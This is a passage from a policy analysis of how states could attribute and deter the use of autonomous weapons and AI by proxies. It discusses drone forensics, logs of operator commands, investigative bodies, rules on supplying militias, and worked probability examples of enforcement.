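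A government also learns less about enforcement from breaking an unsettled norm. In the earlier illustration, one unpunished direct use of a forbidden weapon cut the chance that enforcers were firm from 50% to about 5%. If there is only a 20% chance that firm enforcers would regard the act as a breach, the chance that they are firm falls only to about 45%. But the chance that they would punish this particular act if they attributed it to the government falls from 10% to less than 1%. The government learns that it can probably repeat the act safely, but very little about how others would enforce a clearer rule.

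A government that wants to weaken the norm also has a reason to act openly. Customary law develops from what states do and accept as lawful, so an attack that a state denies does little to establish that such attacks are legal. Russia's objections in Geneva were an open attempt to shape the rules rather than to probe them.

However, other governments may not tolerate from a weaker state what major powers can do openly. They may hold back from punishing Russia or the United States because those countries are powerful, and a sponsor such as Iran could not count on the same restraint. A major power's use of AI at the front also doesn't show how others would respond if a government gave a militia weapons that choose their own targets, and no well-documented case has tested that response.

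Probing is therefore least plausible for the battlefield uses of AI that attract most attention, because major powers already provide the information that probing would yield. It is more plausible for the supply of autonomous weapons to militias. Many governments have said they are worried about the spread of these weapons, but their agreements on AI do not clearly ban supplying them, and nobody knows how these governments would respond if a state did so. If the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce such a ban, states that sponsor militias would have a much clearer limit to test.

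## Attributing AI use, and making its rules harder to probe

A ban on supplying autonomous weapons to militias would deter few sponsors if nobody could show that they had broken it. An accuser would have to establish whether AI did what the norm forbids, who was operating it, and which government, if any, was behind the operator. Evidence on one of these questions may be little help with the others. For example, investigators can trace a drone's wreckage to the factory that built it without learning whether a person approved the strike.

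### Whether AI chose the target

The evidence investigators need depends on how states word the norm. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on autonomous weapons, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so one intact drone might be enough to show that it applies. If the norm instead requires a person to approve every strike, investigators have to reconstruct a particular attack to find out whether someone approved it.

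In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that investigators should concentrate on weapons recovered after combat. Inspectors can look for the centrifuges that a nuclear programme needs, but anyone with basic programming skills can build a simple autonomous weapon. Armies also lose drones in huge numbers, so investigators have plenty to examine.

Kallenborn suggests that if a drone's hardware seems unable to receive commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously, while the lack of a chip designed for AI is strong evidence that it could not. Both inferences need some care, because a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need a receiver either, and ordinary phone processors can run small programs that recognise objects.

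Many recovered drones would have a camera, a capable processor and a radio receiver, and could have operated either autonomously or with human approval. Autonomy may be just a software setting. An engine's serial number often survives the explosion, but an operator sends approval from a control station, and the wreckage contains a trace of it only if the drone recorded the message and its memory survived. UNIDIR warned after the Libyan case that even examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can do.

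Onboard logs are the best evidence of what happened in a strike. They may include the flight path, images and video, and a detailed log could show whether a command arrived before the drone attacked. But military drones may encrypt or erase their data, and a one-way drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes, so drones that fail to explode are especially valuable. Those seized before use are in better condition but have no record of a strike.

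A drone's behaviour may also suggest whether a person or software was controlling it. Kallenborn argues that if hundreds of drones adjust together to unexpected events, instead of just following preset routes, they probably do not each have a human pilot. A reaction too fast for a person would also suggest software control.

Evidence of AI use in hacking is split between companies. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that AI providers see what users ask their models to do, but seldom whether an attack succeeds. Security companies see the resulting traffic on a network or the malicious program on a computer, but usually cannot tell whether AI was involved. There is no agreed standard for recording an incident as AI-related, and a defender trying to stop an attack has little reason to find out whether AI was used. This gap would matter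 for a norm against letting AI agents attack without supervision, but not much for the existing norm on critical infrastructure, which applies whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Who was operating it

When hackers use a commercial model, its provider may have records of their account details, payments, internet addresses and requests, which are often better evidence than anything on the victim's computers. But the Paris Peace Forum describes brokers who open large numbers of fraudulent accounts and resell access to them, so these records may lead only to a broker.

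Hackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers leave no such records, but they lose this advantage if they use someone else's. The malware that Ukraine linked to Russian military intelligence in 2025 sent its requests to Qwen, a downloadable Chinese model, through the hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have had records even though Qwen's developer did not.

Investigators who seize a computer or an intact drone may also find the model itself. They can compare its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of published models. An unaltered copy will match exactly, and a copy that someone has trained further usually remains close to the original. Guessing which model produced a piece of text or code is much less reliable, because people edit the output and developers train models on other models' output. Even a conclusive match with a freely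 available model barely narrows the list of suspects, since anyone could have downloaded it.

Computing records can show who rented processors, when, and how they paid, but usually not what they ran. They are most useful for attributing a large campaign that needs a data centre. They help less with a program that recognises trucks, which could be trained on a single good desktop computer and can run on a drone.

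To attribute a drone strike, investigators have to find the launch site or the people who controlled the drone. Radio signals, captured control stations and fighters' phones can help. A claim of responsibility is weaker evidence, as the Houthis' claim to have attacked Abqaiq showed.

### Who was behind the operator

Serial numbers and shipping papers can show who supplied a weapon, but orders leave traces mainly in communications, payments and the memories of those involved. Kallenborn suggests that governments may intercept discussions of plans to use autonomous weapons. They would then have to decide whether to reveal how they intercepted them.

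The investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 illustrates how far such evidence can go. In July 2014 a missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed the airliner and killed 298 people. Investigators had the wreckage, photographs of the missile launcher on the road and many intercepted phone calls. They traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. In 2023 the investigators said there were strong indications that Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the launcher, but they did not have enough evidence to charge the crew that fired it and suspended the case.

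An autonomous drone could leave even less evidence of this kind. It has no crew to discuss targets over the phone, and its operators may not send it any commands after launch. The software might contain the supplier's instructions, but the militia could have changed it.

A government with incomplete evidence can still accuse the sponsor, expel its diplomats or refuse to sell it drone parts. But Chen and colleagues point out that a public accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures.

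### Who could investigate

No international body is responsible for investigating whether an attack broke a norm on AI, but several kinds of existing organisation could do part of this work.

| Investigator | Existing example | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing treaty body | OPCW | Its members, by vote | None exists for autonomous weapons |
| UN sanctions panel | Panel on Yemen | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Covers only embargoes and other sanctions already in force |
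| Group of governments | Eleven-state team on North Korea | Only its own members | Accused states can call it partisan |
| Private investigators | Conflict Armament Research, AI companies | Anyone who controls access to the evidence | Cannot compel governments to cooperate |
| Independent attribution body | Several proposals for cyberspace | States that refuse to share evidence | Powerful states see little need for it |

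A treaty body would be the strongest option, because it could keep laboratories and trained staff ready and collect weapons for comparison. The OPCW's findings on Syria show that such a body can name a government. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, and Russia or the United States could block any attempt to add them.

One part of the OPCW's 2018 decision might be easier to copy. It lets the OPCW's head provide experts to a member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory, and these experts may help identify the attack's "perpetrators, organizers, sponsors" (quoted in Shany and Schmitt, 2020, *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*). A state hit by an autonomous drone could likewise invite experts to examine the wreckage without the suspected sponsor's consent, although the experts would still lack access to the sponsor's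 records.

Two UN panels show how much depends on the Security Council. The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea closed on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The panel on Yemen survived, although Russia and China objected in 2020 to citing its findings about Iranian-type parts, according to Ajel News' *UN Security Council approves resolution extending Yemen sanctions* (2020). Both abstained when the Council renewed the sanctions in 2025, according to Africanews' *UN Security Council adopts draft resolution extending Yemen sanctions for another year* (2025). In November 2026 the Council unanimously extended the panel's mandate to December 2027, Xinhua reports. A sponsor with a friend among the permanent members may expect that member to tolerate a panel only while its findings do little harm.

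In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to replace the UN panel on North Korea. Nobody outside the group can veto the team's work. The team published its first report in May 2025, about 13 months after the panel closed, and a second that October on North Korea's cyber activities. But *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*, in The Standard, reports that North Korea called the team "recklessly formed". Security Council Report says some Council members also seem to think the team has less authority than a UN panel, and suggests that it could admit more countries and better explain how it works.

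Joint accusations have similar strengths and weaknesses. More than twenty countries blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia, for example. Shany and Schmitt note that governments seldom publish the evidence behind such accusations, which makes them easier to dispute. Private investigators often publish more. But governments may suspect a security company of looking for customers, and an AI company has an interest in how people judge its product.

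### Why nobody has built an independent body

Several organisations have proposed an international body to attribute cyberattacks. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of states that could investigate incidents and recommend ways to de-escalate them. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a public–private organisation whose experts would also review attributions made by others. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested that private experts should attribute attacks without government involvement. States have not adopted any of these proposals.

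Shany and Schmitt discussed the reasons with officials and specialists. Countries with strong intelligence services thought they could already identify attackers, and some valued the freedom that legal ambiguity gave them. States worried that an intergovernmental body would become politicised, but they also disliked the idea of a private body they could not influence. Microsoft's plan met some suspicion because it came from Microsoft.

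Weaker states had more to gain from an independent body. Shany and Schmitt argue that it would help countries that lack the skills to investigate, victims that want others to join an accusation, and organisations such as the EU whose sanctions may have to survive a court challenge. Efrony, another legal scholar, wants the United States and its allies to start such a body themselves and let it gain legitimacy over time. They would not have to wait for Russia to agree, but the body would at first look much like the team on North Korea.

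These proposals concern cyberattacks, and a body for military AI would also need people who can take drones apart. The best start might be a list of laboratories in many countries that a victim could call on, with two of them examining each drone separately. Their findings would be harder to dismiss than those of the victim's allies, and the arrangement would not need a treaty.

### Logs that investigators could demand

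A treaty could require states to record what operators tell an autonomous weapon and to give that record to investigators after a suspicious attack. The control station would need to keep a copy, because the drone may destroy its own copy. Even if the operator cut the link at launch, the station's copy would show whether the operator had given the drone a specific target or a general category such as trucks.

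Governments have already shown they would resist disclosure. In September 2026 Turkey asked the expert group to record that nothing in its final report required states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to a United Nations transcript. A log of commands need not contain any of these, but it would reveal something about how an army fights.

A greater problem is that militias would not keep honest logs. The treaty could allow investigators to draw conclusions from a missing log, but a missing log would be much stronger evidence against a state's own forces than against a proxy. Suppose that investigators are 60% sure that nobody approved a strike. A state's army would produce a log 70% of the time if someone had approved it, and a convincing forgery 10% of the time if nobody had. If no log arrives, the investigators should become about 82% sure that nobody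 approved the strike. Now suppose that a militia would produce a log only 20% of the time even if someone had approved the strike, with the same chance of a forgery. The missing log would raise the investigators' confidence only to about 63%.

### Making suppliers responsible

A rule on supply would make it a violation for a state to give certain autonomous weapons to a militia, whatever the militia did with them. Nobody would have to prove that the state had effective control of a strike. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already contain rules of this kind.

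A rule on supply makes a violation easier to prove, but other governments still have to decide to punish it. The arms embargo on the Houthis is such a rule, and Iran kept supplying them. A new rule would also bind only the states that accepted it, unless the Security Council imposed it.

A sponsor could also deliver a drone in pieces. The Council is dealing with this problem in Yemen, where ordinary electronic parts end up in weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate argued in a Council debate that the embargo already prohibits supplying components. Libnanews' *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer* (2026) reports that the Council still has to specify controls on components with both civilian and military uses before January 2027. Software is even harder to control, because a militia can download it. A ban on every part of an autonomous drone would include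 cameras and phone processors, but a narrow ban would be easy to avoid.

### Reporting transfers and incidents

Since the early 1990s the UN has asked governments to report their exports and imports of major weapons each year, but reporting is voluntary. States could extend these reports to autonomous weapons and include serial numbers, buyers and thefts.

Reports of lawful drone sales would be useful even though a government that secretly arms a militia will not report doing so. Investigators who found a drone in a militia's hands could identify its last declared owner. If that owner said the drone was stolen, investigators could check whether the owner had reported the theft before the attack. This would not help with drones that a sponsor builds itself and never declares.

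Governments could also report suspected AI incidents in a common format, which would make it easier to spot a series of small attacks that different countries had treated as unrelated. However, the reports might reveal more attacks without showing who was responsible, which can weaken deterrence in Baliga and colleagues' model. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) proposes that states also review one another's cyber policies and public record, but says many governments would probably refuse. Such reviews could not cover operations that nobody has admitted to.

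### Responses agreed in advance

A sponsor learns less from a probe if other governments have already said how they will respond and are likely to follow through. Those governments could agree to make a public accusation when the evidence is fairly good, sanction particular companies when it is stronger, and impose wider sanctions when there is little doubt.

The EU has some of the tools for this. It adopted a plan for joint responses to cyberattacks in 2017 and a system of sanctions in 2019. But Shany and Schmitt point out that the sanctions rules do not specify how strong the evidence must be, or require the country proposing a penalty to share its intelligence. Each member state still decides for itself whether to blame a foreign government.

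A published scale would also help the sponsor. If it knew that serious penalties began at 75% confidence, it could try to leave enough doubt to keep confidence below that level. Governments could keep the thresholds secret and announce only that they would respond within, say, two months. But then outsiders could not tell whether they had kept to the plan, and governments could more easily abandon it when the suspect was a major trading partner. Governments may also use a mild first step as an excuse for never taking a harsher one.

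### Penalties for firms that equip proxies

Companies are often easier to punish than governments. A manufacturer may have foreign bank accounts and customers, and a hosting company needs a reputation for reliability. Chatham House's findings on LockBit suggest that damage to a business's reputation can last longer than the loss of its servers. Governments could penalise firms that knowingly supply proxies with drone parts, rent them servers or resell them access to AI models.

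It is hard to prove that a company knowingly supplied a part. Some of the branded parts in Houthi weapons are counterfeit, so a German company's name on a sensor does not show that the company made it, let alone that it knew where the part would end up. If governments punished firms without proof of knowledge, honest exporters would bear much of the burden, while smugglers could set up new companies under other names.

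It would be fairer to punish a firm for what it does after a warning. Investigators could tell a manufacturer which distributor its parts had passed through, and governments could penalise the manufacturer if it kept selling to that distributor without checking the buyers. This would be slow, but it would make the sponsor keep finding new suppliers. The sponsor would learn little from these penalties about whether governments were willing to punish it directly.

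### Refusing malfunction as an excuse

States could agree that a government must answer for its autonomous systems even when they behave unexpectedly. The expert group's draft clause on responsibility and machines is a step towards this, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed it. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects goes further. It makes a state liable for damage its satellites do on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

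But treating every accident as an attack would be dangerous. A government that expected the same punishment for both would have no reason to warn others that it had lost control of a weapon, and a victim might retaliate against a genuine mistake. States could avoid this by separating compensation from punishment. The government responsible would have to pay for the damage and stop using the system until it had found the fault. It would face further penalties only if there was evidence of intent or recklessness, or if it refused to pay or suspend the system.

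This would make the excuse more expensive, but a rich state might be willing to pay for a test. It would also do little about proxies unless the rule covered suppliers, because a sponsor could say that the weapon belonged to the militia and that the militia was therefore responsible for the malfunction.

### The market strike under a rule on supply

In the earlier example, a government gave autonomous drones to a militia, and one hit a market and killed thirty civilians. The invented numbers below illustrate what a rule on supply would change.

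Suppose investigators trace the engine to the supplier's factory, and a second drone, which failed to explode, contains software that can choose targets. The militia says that a fighter approved the strike. The investigators are 95% sure that the militia launched the drone, 60% sure that nobody approved the target, and 20% sure that the supplier controlled the operation. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the supplier was responsible for an unapproved strike is only about 11%.

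To show a breach of the supply rule, they would need to establish only that the government delivered the drone and that the software was on it at the time. If they are 90% sure of the first and 80% sure of the second, the chance of a breach is 72%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the militia installed the software itself. States could reduce that doubt by also banning drones that are easy to convert, but the ban would cover many ordinary drones.

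Suppose the governments have agreed to sanction a drone's manufacturer once they are 70% sure of a breach. They would now act without knowing whether a person had approved the strike. The supplier could say that the militia had stolen the drones, but it would have to explain why it had not reported the theft.

A sponsor considering a probe would face a much higher risk of punishment, but it would also learn more if it went unpunished. Suppose it thinks the enforcers are equally likely to be firm or weak, as in the earlier illustration. If firm enforcers could act after 11% of such strikes, one unpunished strike would lower the sponsor's estimate of the chance that they are firm from 50% to only about 47%. If they could act after 72%, the estimate would fall to about 22%. Governments that made violations easier to prove and then failed to punish them would therefore give a sponsor much better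 evidence of their weakness than it could get today.
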